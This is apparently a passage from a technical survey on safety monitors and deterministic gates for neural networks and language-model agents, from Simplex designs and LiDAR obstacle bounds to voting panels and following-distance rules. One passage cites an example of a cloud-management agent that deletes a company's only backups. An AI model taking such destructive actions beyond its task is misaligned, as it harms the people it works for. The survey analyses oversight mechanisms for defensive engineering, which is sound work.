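An active-monitor pair suits functions that are more dangerous when wrong than when missing. A backup channel suits functions that must continue, but it depends on the main channel detecting its own faults. Perception networks are a poor match for this pattern because a network that misses a pedestrian produces the same kind of output as it does when the road is clear. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that such systems can diagnose themselves. They therefore consider combining the two patterns,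 so that a separate monitor detects the problem and switches to the backup, as in a Simplex design.

The monitor needs a way to detect the problem. If it examines the network's inputs, it needs a description of the conditions in which the network performs badly. That description comes from the network's developers, who work to a lower assurance level than the monitor requires. If it examines only the outputs, it needs a definition of a safe output that doesn't depend on the inputs. However, the same ten-degree steering angle may be right on a bend but cause a fatal crash on a bridge.

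Fenn and colleagues also warn against sharing code between a neural network and its monitor. Developers usually clean up sensor data before passing it to the network. If the monitor uses the same cleaned data, the clean-up code has to meet the monitor's assurance level, because an error in it could give both components bad data. In aviation, if designers have already lowered the network's assurance level because another aircraft system protects against its errors, adding a monitor does not let them lower it again.

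For the highest level, current practice would also require the monitor to detect every failure condition of the learned component under all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether this is feasible. If the monitor has to judge uncertain evidence to decide whether to switch, it may become as hard to verify as the network.

### One computer with two isolated domains

Designers must also protect the monitor from interference by the neural network's software. They can put the two on separate computers, but small robots often lack the space and power. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put both on one chip and separate them with a hypervisor, which divides a computer into virtual machines with their own memory and processor cores. Several team members have financial ties to Accelerat, the company behind the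 hypervisor.

The "rich" domain runs the neural network under Linux. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and the simple controller, and is the only one that can send commands to the motors. The safety claim therefore also relies on the hypervisor, and a fault in it could undermine both domains.

The first machine is an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor calculates an instability index, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. When the index reaches 1, the simple controller takes over from the network and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Apart from the start-up procedure that swings the pendulum upright, the switching logic has two states and two thresholds.

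The two domains differ most in timing. In 10,000 measurements, calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds and running the state machine at most 3.1 microseconds. The full round trip through Linux and the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The motor needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, so the slowest round trip left less than 1% of the period to spare.

None of the 10,000 answers in that sample was late, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 250 commands a second, that would be one late answer about every 13 seconds. The monitor therefore checks whether a fresh command has arrived, and the simple controller can take over if it has not. With this check, a late answer reduces performance but does not make the pendulum fall.

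This monitor has explicit states and thresholds, like a protection relay, but its proof is incomplete and it still depends on test evidence. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that it should predict the next state before passing on a command, because a single bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region. They left the prediction out to save computing time. They argue that their estimate of the region is cautious, and note that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the region while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found no unsafe states inside, but concede that sampling provides no guarantee.

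Their second machine, a wheeled rover, drives along a corridor. Its monitor reduces each laser scan to the distances ahead, to the left and to the right. As obstacles get closer, the safe domain limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The team set the distance for each limit by experiment, because the wheels slide on the corridor floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. At its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time.

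They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed command from 1 to 2 metres per second. The safe domain reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. This is encouraging, but the attack also exposes a weakness in the safety argument for the rover's sides. The team had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 metres wide. They justified this partly by noting that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. The attack removed that limit, so the side protection had depended on a property of the same network it was meant to guard against.

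The rover's safe domain is also much larger than a relay. It runs a reduced version of Linux and ROS 2, a common set of robotics software, which the team found sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Isolating this code from the neural network protects it from interference but does not make it verifiable.

### A classical driving stack beside a neural network

Some production cars now use a similar arrangement. NVIDIA, which supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, says it pairs an end-to-end AI system with a "parallel classical safety stack". An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-written stages. NVIDIA says the AI stack does the core driving, while the classical stack adds redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA also plans parallel stacks for a new S-Class intended for robotaxi services, according to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz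 Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*.

These cars show that a large supplier considers the extra stack worth its cost. They are weaker evidence that a proof protects the passengers. "Classical" describes how engineers wrote the software, not whether they verified it, and a classical planner can still take its list of obstacles from a neural network. The protection also depends on what the car does when the stacks disagree. If the AI stack plans to continue and the classical one plans to brake, a fixed rule to brake gives a much stronger guarantee than a program that weighs the two plans.

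The CLA also won a top award from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. Euro NCAP rates crash protection as well as crash avoidance, so the award does not measure what the classical stack contributes.

### Rules for what a language model may do

Language models can now use software tools to take actions outside the conversation, such as setting a heater or deleting a file. A developer can tell the model never to heat a flask above 120 °C, but the model won't follow that instruction every time. Ordinary code between the model and the heater can check each requested temperature and block any above the limit. The model proposes actions while the code determines which ones are carried out.

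Grosvenor and colleagues build their engineering system on this division. They write that controllability has to mean "a check that can refuse an action", not a request to be careful. Their language models translate what people want into structured records with explicit units, which a rules engine can test. Breaching a single hard limit blocks an action, however well it scores otherwise. A second language model would be a weaker check because it may share the first one's training and therefore its blind spots.

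They also compared their automated simulations of airflow around aircraft with and without the rule layer. They credit the layer with 13 points of "boundary-layer capture", a measure of how well the simulation represents the thin layer of air next to the surface. Fixed rules can therefore improve results when they encode good engineering practice. We can infer little from this figure about how many ordinary tasks a language-model agent could still complete behind a strict gate, because there the rules mainly remove options.

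*Safe-SDL* proposes a more elaborate gate for laboratories in which AI plans the experiments. A small trusted program called the safety kernel decides whether each physical action may go ahead. Every request follows the same sequence:

1. The AI planner submits the change it wants to make, and the system logs it.
2. The system reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. A simulation of the laboratory carries out the action.
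4. The kernel compares the simulated results with fixed limits, such as maximum temperatures and pressures.
5. If they pass, the hardware carries out the action while sensors check that it follows the prediction.
6. The system confirms the final state and releases the equipment.

If the check or the physical action fails, the system aborts the request. The simulation covers the whole movement because a collision can happen between safe start and end points. For example, after filling a test tube, a robot must raise the pipette before moving it sideways, or it will hit the glass. Checking this rule only requires comparing the height of the tip with the height of the rim.

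*Safe-SDL* takes this sequence from databases, which can undo a failed transaction completely. Laboratories often can't, since stopping a pump does not separate chemicals that have already mixed. The fourth step also relies on the simulation, and if the simulation underestimates the heat from a reaction, the kernel can work as specified and still approve an action that causes an explosion. Engineers can prove that no action skips the check, but they need experiments to show that the check uses the right numbers.

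Serban also suggests simple rules for rejecting some of a network's outputs. If a drone's vision system reports a bird at an altitude where birds do not fly, the drone can check its altimeter and reject the report. This check is easy to verify, but it depends on an assumption about how high birds fly, which is harder to verify. If the designer sets the limit too low, the rule will reject correct reports of birds above it.

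### A gate that remains probabilistic

Rules work best when designers can describe the forbidden actions in advance. He and Yu (2026) argue in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that this is often impossible for AI agents that manage cloud computing systems. In one of their examples, an agent that has to fix a slow database connection opens the database to the whole internet. They use it to show that fixed policies lack context, but the example is unconvincing because a rule against exposing any database to the internet would block the change without any context.

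In their other, harder example, an agent that needs disk space finds a backup folder called "active", misinterprets the name, and deletes the company's only current backups. A rule against deleting anything in that folder would prevent this but also block legitimate cleanup. A rule requiring another tested copy before any deletion would be better, but somebody has to think of it before the accident.

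He and Yu therefore have several language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, vote on each proposed change. Each approving vote counts as its weight w times a confidence score c based partly on the model's past reliability. The change passes only if

Σ wc ≥ τ

where the sum covers the approving votes and the threshold τ rises with the potential damage. Some roles can also veto a change. In tests based on 500 scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3% with the panel. He and Yu, who were evaluating an extension of their own organisation's system, left ambiguous scenarios out of these results, though ambiguous cases are where a panel's judgement would matter most.

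He and Yu prove that if the gate works correctly and nobody steals its keys, no change can happen without valid signed votes from the right panel. They do not claim to prove that an approved change is safe. At the measured rate, about 3 of every 1,000 unsafe proposals would pass with valid signatures.

That rate also depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each wrongly approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a change passes only if all three approve it. Then 0.6% of unsafe changes pass if the models' errors are independent, but 18.5% pass if the models always err on the same changes. He and Yu select models whose past errors overlap less, but they have to estimate the overlap from data and update that estimate as the models change.

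The panel also takes a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. That is acceptable for many changes to a cloud system but far too slow for a rover that must decide every tenth of a second. The two kinds of gate can be combined, because He and Yu's gate also checks fixed conditions before it carries out a change. Designers can put known limits into those conditions and leave the remaining judgements to the panel.

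### When the gate depends on a learned sensor

A deterministic gate that gets its measurements from a neural network inherits the network's errors, as with the overlooked concrete block. The kind of error determines what the gate can do about it.

Designers can add a margin for an error if they know its maximum size. At 20 metres per second, the stopping vehicle needed 27.5 metres of clear road before it could accelerate. If its distance sensor is never wrong by more than 2 metres, raising the threshold to 29.5 metres restores the guarantee. But if a network overlooks an obstacle, the reported distance may be 100 metres too long, which is more than any practical margin can cover.

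Fenn and colleagues discuss a design for cars that shows the same limit. A network draws a box around each object it detects, and a simple program enlarges the box so that it is certain to contain the whole object. Let τ now be the smallest overlap between the network's box and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Multiplying the width and height of the network's box by

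2/τ − 1

is always enough, if the box keeps its centre. With an overlap of at least 0.8, the factor is 1.5. With 0.5 it is 3, and the car may start braking for pedestrians who are well outside its path. As the overlap approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and if the network misses a pedestrian, there is no box to enlarge. The theorem also assumes that the overlap on the road is no worse than the overlap the developers measured.

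Another approach uses the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. If a network reports high uncertainty about how slippery the road is, the gate can assume the worst plausible value. As with Crenshaw's model cars, this helps only if the network reports high uncertainty when it is wrong. Suppose a network misses 2% of pedestrians and reports high uncertainty in three-quarters of those cases. The gate can brake in those cases, but the system will still miss the other 0.5% of pedestrians, a figure engineers can establish only by testing.

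Some designs relax the safety margin when the surroundings seem less dangerous. Fenn and colleagues object that recognising the surroundings is often the same perception problem the gate was meant to protect against. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are also learned, so the designer already needs trustworthy perception to check whether the perception can be trusted.

Nesti and colleagues avoid this circularity on their rover by giving the monitor only laser distances, which it can process without a neural network. They recorded no missed obstacles and expect that a miss would usually require a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack. That may be too optimistic in a building with glass doors, because a laser beam can pass through the glass and measure the distance to the wall behind it. Fenn and colleagues report other researchers' objection that the main system's perception will surely be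 more capable than the monitor's. A simpler sensor can provide an independent check, but only for obstacles it can detect.

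## Detecting obstacles with geometry to catch a neural network's misses

Designers who use a simple sensor to check a neural network need to know in advance which obstacles the sensor is certain to detect. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) determined this for a laser scanner and used the result to calculate a speed limit. Below that speed, a car should stop before reaching any stationary obstacle above a certain height, even if its neural network has missed it.

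Bansal and colleagues chose this kind of error after reading the public investigation reports on four fatal crashes involving automated driving. In three of them, the system did not detect an obstacle. The obstacle was a truck in one crash, a white semi-trailer in another, and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a road barrier) in the third. In the fourth crash, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. They caution that these errors did not necessarily cause the crashes.

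Newer networks still make such errors. *TRIM* (2026) reports that networks that process laser scans can miss a pedestrian or cyclist while appearing to work reliably, and that the planning software receives no warning. It proposes a monitor that checks the network's internal activity over several scans for signs of a miss. The monitor distinguished failures better than one that checked a single scan at a time, but engineers would still know its error rate only from tests. Perception Simplex instead uses an older geometric algorithm that involves no learning.

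### Reducing the requirement to "something is there"

A perception network usually outputs each object's type, size and position. Bansal and colleagues asked how much of this information a car needs if it only has to avoid collisions.

Their argument that it does not need the object's class is short. Let O₁, O₂, …, O_M be the areas that the obstacles occupy, and let x be the car's position. The car avoids a collision if x is outside every one of these areas. But

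x ∉ O₁ and x ∉ O₂ and … and x ∉ O_M

means exactly the same as

x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

The second line of defense needs only the combined area that obstacles occupy, so a map that marks each patch of ground as occupied or free is enough. The map doesn't need to distinguish a truck from a pedestrian. In Tempe, such a map would have stayed the same each time the system reclassified what it had detected.

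This is enough for stationary obstacles. If an obstacle is moving, the car needs to know where the obstacle could be over the next few seconds, and knowing its class helps to predict that. Bansal and colleagues avoid the prediction by computing an "existence region", which contains every place the obstacle could reach given its position, speed and maximum acceleration. Without a class, the software has to assume an acceleration high enough for any kind of obstacle. This makes the region larger, so the car brakes more often than it needs to.

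They simplify the other properties similarly. An obstacle's height matters only because the car can drive under some things, such as overhead signs. The car can ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind another, because avoiding the nearer one is enough. Overestimates of distance need a strict limit because they can cause a crash. An underestimate makes the car brake early, which is inconvenient but doesn't cause it to hit the obstacle. The software then has to find only the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting the obstacle.

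The driving software in their experiments was Apollo 5.0, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. A separate safety layer checks Apollo's list of objects whenever either list changes:

1. The geometric algorithm lists the obstacles it has found in the laser scan.
2. For each one, the safety layer checks whether Apollo's list contains an object that covers it.
3. If not, it checks whether the car and the obstacle could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
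4. If they could, it applies the emergency brake.

In all other cases Apollo keeps control, apart from a cap on the car's speed.

### How the algorithm tells an obstacle from the road

The scanner is a LiDAR, which measures distance by sending out laser beams and timing their reflections. A typical one has a rotating vertical stack of lasers, so each position gives a column of measurements, called returns, from the lowest beam to the highest.

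Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, describe the algorithm, Depth Clustering. For two successive returns in a column, it calculates how steeply the line between them rises:

α = arctan(Δz/Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. α is 0° on a flat road, where both returns are at the same height, and 90° on a vertical surface, where one is directly above the other. The algorithm assumes that the lowest return comes from the road, then works upwards and looks for a sudden change in α. Bansal and colleagues treat a change of more than 10° as the start of an obstacle, and count every return above it in the column as part of the obstacle.

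*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this method always detects a vertical obstacle tall enough for two successive beams to hit it. The angle is 0° on the road and 90° between the two returns on the obstacle. It makes this 90° change in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold.

When only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if arctan(h/g) is more than 10°, where h is the height at which the beam hits and g is the gap between the obstacle and the last return from the road.

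The cars that recorded the Waymo Open Dataset carried a scanner 2.184 metres above the road. If a scanner at that height has beams 0.3° apart and an obstacle is 20 metres away, a beam pointing 6.4° below the horizontal reaches the road 53 centimetres in front of the obstacle. The next beam, at 6.1°, hits the obstacle 4.7 centimetres above the road, so the line between the two points slopes at only about 5°. A third beam, at 5.8°, arrives at a height of 15 centimetres. It hits a box 20 centimetres tall, giving the algorithm the second point on the obstacle that it needs to detect the box, but it passes over a plank 10 centimetres tall, and the algorithm classifies the plank as road.

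A lower threshold would detect lower obstacles but also cause more false alarms from bumps and slopes. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss used 5°, which would barely have detected the plank.

Because the beams spread out with distance, an obstacle farther away has to be taller to catch them. The exact minimum height rises and falls as the obstacle moves between beams, so Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the peaks. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be above the minimum if

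y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the threshold. They also work out versions for sloping roads, leaning surfaces, surfaces that start above the ground (such as the back of a car), and small errors in the measured distance. The result is something a regulator could use directly, for example by requiring cars to detect everything taller than 10 centimetres at a certain distance.

### The conditions behind the bound

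The proof assumes that every beam hitting a solid surface within range reflects strongly enough for the sensor to record it. Dust, smoke, fog and rain can prevent this, and so can surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.

The obstacle must also be wide enough that it can't fit between two neighbouring columns of beams. If the scanner takes a column every Ψ degrees, the necessary width at distance x is

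πΨx/180

For the Waymo scanner, with steps of 0.136°, the necessary width is about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. Bansal and colleagues call the condition minimally restrictive, which is fair for that scanner. But the scanner in their simulation takes a column only every 1°, so the necessary width is already about 37 centimetres at 21 metres, and a signpost can be much thinner than that.

Finally, at least one return must come from the road in front of the obstacle, because the algorithm has to start from a piece of road. The Waymo scanner's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away, and the simulated scanner's lowest beam reaches it 3.9 metres away. Detecting nearer obstacles requires additional sensors mounted lower on the car.

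The proof takes the minimum obstacle height as given. Bansal and colleagues assume that regulations will state how tall an obstacle must be before a car has to detect it. Their simulation uses 0.75 metres, for the back of a saloon car. A person lying in the road is much lower, so the car would have to drive more slowly to have the same guarantee.

### From a detection distance to a speed limit

Let D be the distance available for stopping, v the car's speed, a its braking deceleration and L the delay before it starts to brake. The car covers vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so at the highest safe speed

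D = vL + v²/(2a)

Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0, and the positive solution is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the formula printed in *Perception Simplex*, the square root also covers the final aL. That must be a mistake, because aL is a speed and the other terms under the root are squares of speeds. With a delay of half a second, the printed formula would allow the simulated car to drive at 18.1 metres per second, slightly faster than with no delay, when the correct limit is 14.4. The paper's derivation leads to the correct formula, and at the very short delay used in the paper, the two versions differ by less than 0.1 metres per second.

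Bansal and colleagues use a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 10 milliseconds and a safety margin of 0.1 metres. Their speed limit is 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. The car needs 21.1 metres to stop from that speed, so with the margin the algorithm must be certain to detect the obstacle at about 21.2 metres. The guarantee uses only about the first fifth of the sensor's 100-metre range.

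The coarse spacing of the beams explains most of this loss. The simulated scanner has 32 lasers spread over about 41°. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are half a metre apart at 21 metres. The Waymo scanner has 64 lasers within 20°, which puts them about 12 centimetres apart at the same distance. For that scanner, Bansal and colleagues report that the exact minimum height stays below 0.5 metres out to its 75-metre range. The same formula would then allow about 33 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, for obstacles at least half a metre tall.

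Bad weather shortens the sensor's range. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues reduce the range in proportion to how much more the air weakens the beam than clear air does. Haze weakens it ten times as much, so the range falls to a tenth, and dense fog weakens it a hundred times as much, so the range falls to a hundredth. The speeds below for haze and fog are calculated from their formula and settings, and they did not test those speeds.

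| Air | Sensor range | Detection distance used | Speed from the formula | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 m | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s | Holds under the stated conditions |
| Haze | 10 m | 10 m | 12.1 m/s | Holds if the car knows its range has fallen |
| Dense fog | 1 m | 1 m | 3.6 m/s | Lapses |

The formula still gives a speed in dense fog, but the car can't rely on it. The scanner is 2.3 metres above the road, and its lowest beam travels about 4.5 metres before reaching the road. If fog cuts the range to 1 metre, the scanner gets no returns from the road, which the algorithm needs as its starting point. Designers would need a separate rule that stops the car well before the range falls that far.

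The rule of thumb probably overstates the effect of haze because it treats absorption by the air as the only limit on range, whereas reflected light also spreads out and weakens with distance in clean air. But fog can also produce false early returns, which a shorter range does not account for. The car also has to measure visibility before it can choose a speed, and Bansal and colleagues leave this to other research.

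### Tests on recorded scans

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the 202 validation scenes of the Waymo Open Dataset. The scenes included city streets, residential areas with pedestrians, and highways. A detection counted if it covered at least 75% of the obstacle as seen from the car and did not overestimate the distance by more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

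| Obstacles in the 16 scenes | Count |
|---|---|
| All labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Left after removing those too close for a road return in front of them | 93,030 |
| Of these, obstacles that posed a collision risk | 7,565 |
| Detected according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses | 163 |

Bansal and colleagues then inspected all 163 apparent misses by hand. In 153 cases, they concluded that the dataset's label was wrong, because the box around the obstacle was visibly too large or out of place. In one example, the detection covered 73.5% of an oversized box, just short of the threshold. The other ten cases were the same vehicle in successive scans. The algorithm had found the vehicle but split it into two boxes, one of which failed the distance test. The researchers counted these ten cases as detections too, which left no misses.

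These explanations are plausible, and an algorithm that detects 98% of obstacles before any corrections clearly works. But the inspectors knew which answer would favour their algorithm, and they describe inspecting only the apparent misses. They would not have caught a wrong label that made a real miss look like a detection.

The effective sample is also smaller than 7,565 obstacles, because many are the same vehicle or person in successive scans and all come from 16 scenes. If the obstacles were independent, the absence of misses would put the true miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 by the rule of three. The results table also omits false alarms, so it does not show how often the algorithm would have braked unnecessarily.

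### Simulated crashes

Bansal and colleagues also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane. The car started at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and one of ten distances from the vehicle, from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each of the 80 combinations ten times in each of three set-ups. In the first, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, the best any safety system could do. In the third, Perception Simplex was active and they deleted the obstacle from the list that Apollo sent to the safety layer.

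At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as immediate full braking. Some collisions were still unavoidable. A car at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision when it started 10 metres from the obstacle. The guarantee applies only when a car approaches an obstacle from beyond the detection distance, so it does not cover obstacles that suddenly appear closer than that.

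Above the limit, Perception Simplex had more collisions than immediate full braking, as the theory predicts. Some of the faster cars still stopped in time, sometimes because the scanner detected the vehicle earlier than the cautious straight-line bound guarantees, and sometimes because a false alarm made the car brake early. Apollo's own commands also slowed the car in runs that started far from the obstacle, so the simulations do not completely separate the effect of the safety layer from that of the driving software. Bansal and colleagues excluded the 0.3% of runs in which a very fast car became unstable and left the road.

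They also measured how long each layer took to compute its results:

| Layer | Task | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Finding objects | 69.4 ms | 128.6 ms |
| Apollo | Combining sensor results | 0.9 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Safety layer | Finding obstacles | 7.3 ms | 38.4 ms |
| Safety layer | Comparing lists and deciding whether to brake | 0.4 ms | 9.8 ms |

On average, the safety layer takes about a ninth as long as Apollo. This speed is a practical advantage of solving a simpler problem, because a car that reacts sooner can drive faster with the same stopping distance.

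### Errors in the speed limit

The theorem defines L as the worst-case delay. Bansal and colleagues set it to 10 milliseconds, but the worst times in the table add up to 48.2. Their figure is closer to the average of 7.7. At 17.71 metres per second, the car travels another 68 centimetres in the extra 38 milliseconds. The safety margin covers 10 centimetres of that, so a car that detected an obstacle only at the guaranteed distance would still hit it at about 3 metres per second. Using the measured worst case lowers the speed limit to 17.4 metres per second.

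The table also leaves out the time the software spends waiting for data. Nesti and colleagues note that a LiDAR typically delivers ten scans a second, so an obstacle that comes within the detection distance just after one scan may not be captured until the next, 100 milliseconds later. Including this wait lowers the limit to 16.7.

The margin for distance errors is also too small. The speed calculation allows for an error of only 0.1 metres, but the tests on recorded scans accepted overestimates of up to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, which is almost 1.2 metres at 21 metres. A 0.1-metre margin may be enough for a simulated scanner, but a real car would need a margin that matches the errors its designers accept.

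With all these corrections, the limit is about 16.3 metres per second, 8% lower than the published one. It would fall further if designers included the time real brakes take to build up force. These changes don't undermine the method. An engineer can trace each number to its source, find the wrong one and recalculate the limit in a minute, which is a large part of why the algorithm is verifiable.

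### Obstacles and errors outside the proof

A more serious gap is that the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering then groups the remaining returns into objects and filters out noise, and Bansal and colleagues leave those steps to future work. They explain that the steps reduce false alarms, but a step that discards suspicious returns can also discard a real obstacle.

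The grouping step uses a different angle from the road test, although its usual threshold is also 10°. *A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods* (2021) describes it as the angle between a laser beam and the line joining two neighbouring returns. If one return is much farther away than the other, the line runs almost along the beam, so the angle is small and the algorithm assigns the returns to different objects. *Adaptive Denoising-Enhanced LiDAR Odometry for Degeneration Resilience in Diverse Terrains* (2023) uses another method because it finds that the choice of threshold affects which small groups the program removes.

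This matters most at the edge of the guaranteed region. According to the theorem, two returns from a narrow obstacle are enough to mark it as "not road". If the program then deletes every group of fewer than, say, five returns, the obstacle disappears from the list and the car doesn't brake. The grouping step also split one vehicle into two boxes in ten successive Waymo scans. The split did no harm in that case, but it was unexpected behavior from the unproved part of the algorithm.

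The proof also simplifies the road test. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss smooth the angles in each column before comparing them, because some LiDAR scanners produce many false measurements. They also compare each angle with those in the neighbouring columns. The theorem covers only unsmoothed angles within a single column. Smoothing spreads out sudden changes, so an obstacle that just exceeds the threshold in the theorem might fall below it in the original program. To close these gaps, engineers could extend the proof to the whole program, or have the safety layer brake for any return that the proved test marks as an obstacle. The second option is easier, but would probably cause more false alarms.

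Moving obstacles are a larger problem in real traffic. The theorem covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, which only leave it more room, but not those that approach the car or cross its path. The crash attenuator in the team's survey was stationary, but the pedestrian in Tempe was walking across the road, so the guarantee would not have applied to her. The safety layer might still have braked and reduced the speed of the impact. Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 extension by Bansal and colleagues, still assumes static obstacles and working sensors, and describes crossing traffic as an open problem.

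The safety layer also corrects only missed detections. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If Apollo misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the safety layer releases the brake, even if the car then hits the deer. They chose this because avoiding the deer may cause a worse collision with other vehicles, and the safety layer cannot judge whether it would. Likewise, if Apollo detects a parked truck but wrongly expects it to drive away, the safety layer does nothing.

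## What functionality is lost and how much can be recovered

Perception Simplex, which checks a car's neural network against geometry measured by laser, makes the car safer but less useful, because the car has to drive more slowly and brakes for some obstacles it could have passed. Other verified mechanisms cause similar losses of functionality. Researchers have started to measure these losses and recover some of them.

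### How a verified mechanism costs functionality

A verified component usually provides less detailed information than a neural network. The geometric detector marks ground as occupied or free but does not distinguish obstacles in the car's own lane from those in the next one, so the car makes unnecessary stops. When Bansal and colleagues simulated a car passing an obstacle in a nearby lane, a car using the network alone finished all ten runs, while a car with Perception Simplex finished one.

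The guarantee also limits how fast the car can drive. With the scanner in the original simulations, the guarantee holds only up to about 64 kilometres per hour, which is below normal motorway speed.

A vehicle has to move more slowly if its designers plan for the worst case. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) simulated an air taxi that must be able to stop and hover if it finds an obstacle beneath it (*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*). In good conditions it can slow down at up to 4.69 metres per second squared, a limit they set for passenger comfort. They estimate that it would manage only 1.34 metres per second squared with a wind of 6 metres per second, 10% more mass and two failed engines. The highest safe speed is roughly proportional to the square root of this deceleration, so a designer who always assumes the worst case limits the descent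 to about 53% of the speed that would be safe in good conditions.

A verified controller is also harder to adapt, because engineers have to redo at least part of the proof after any change. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to certify one setting of the baseline controller for their wheeled robot. Their model has only two state variables, the robot's distance from the path and its heading error, and each extra variable adds a great deal of computation. The result covers only the range of curves they chose in advance.

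### The price of a formal following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that researchers at Intel and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, designed so that their safety could be proved. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that each rule combines a condition the car can check from current positions and speeds with a response, such as braking. The response avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds.

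For two cars in one lane, the condition is that the gap must be larger than

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or larger than zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take to start braking, and a is the most it could accelerate in that time. It then brakes at b, while the front car may brake at up to B. The first three terms are the switching threshold for a car approaching a wall, with the response time in place of the time between checks. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

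The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough because the proof assumes that B is larger than b, so the front car slows down faster than the rear one. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. If the rear car had the better brakes, the gap could be smallest while both were still moving. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 35 metres per second, and the front car at 4 from 30. If we ignore the response time, any gap would satisfy the formula, but the rear car would come about 3 metres closer before the speeds matched.

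Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8. The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it brakes and 124 metres while braking, and the front car needs 56 metres to stop. The required gap is therefore about 83 metres. If every car is 5 metres long and follows at this distance, one lane carries about 1,225 vehicles an hour. With a gap of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds of driving, it would carry 2,160.

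The table shows what happens if a designer relaxes one setting at a time by a quarter.

| Setting changed | Required gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 m | 1,225 |
| Own braking: 5 instead of 4 m/s² | 58 m | 1,705 |
| Front car's braking: 6 instead of 8 m/s² | 64 m | 1,556 |
| Response time: 0.375 instead of 0.5 s | 76 m | 1,328 |
| Own acceleration: 2.25 instead of 3 m/s² | 80 m | 1,269 |

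The braking assumed for the rear car adds the most to the required gap. Even with no response time, the gap would be 56 metres, because the rule assumes that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. Slower traffic recovers only part of the lost capacity. With the original settings, a lane carries at most about 1,740 cars an hour, at a speed of about 34 kilometres per hour.

Hasuo describes b as the hardest *comfortable* braking and B as emergency braking. Much of the 83 metres is therefore there for the passengers' comfort. If the rear car could brake at 5.8 metres per second squared in an emergency, a gap of 45 metres would satisfy the rule. A designer could use the harder braking in the safety condition and accept an occasional unpleasant stop for passengers.

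The case for cautious settings is partly legal. RSS includes principles such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly. Hasuo argues that these principles help establish who is liable after a crash, and that manufacturers need to know where their liability ends. He also points to efforts to use RSS in the IEEE 2846 standard. A manufacturer liable for every rear-end collision has good reason to choose a long gap. If a car with the original settings followed at 45 metres and braked no harder than 4 metres per second squared, it could hit the stopped car in front at 17.5 metres per second.

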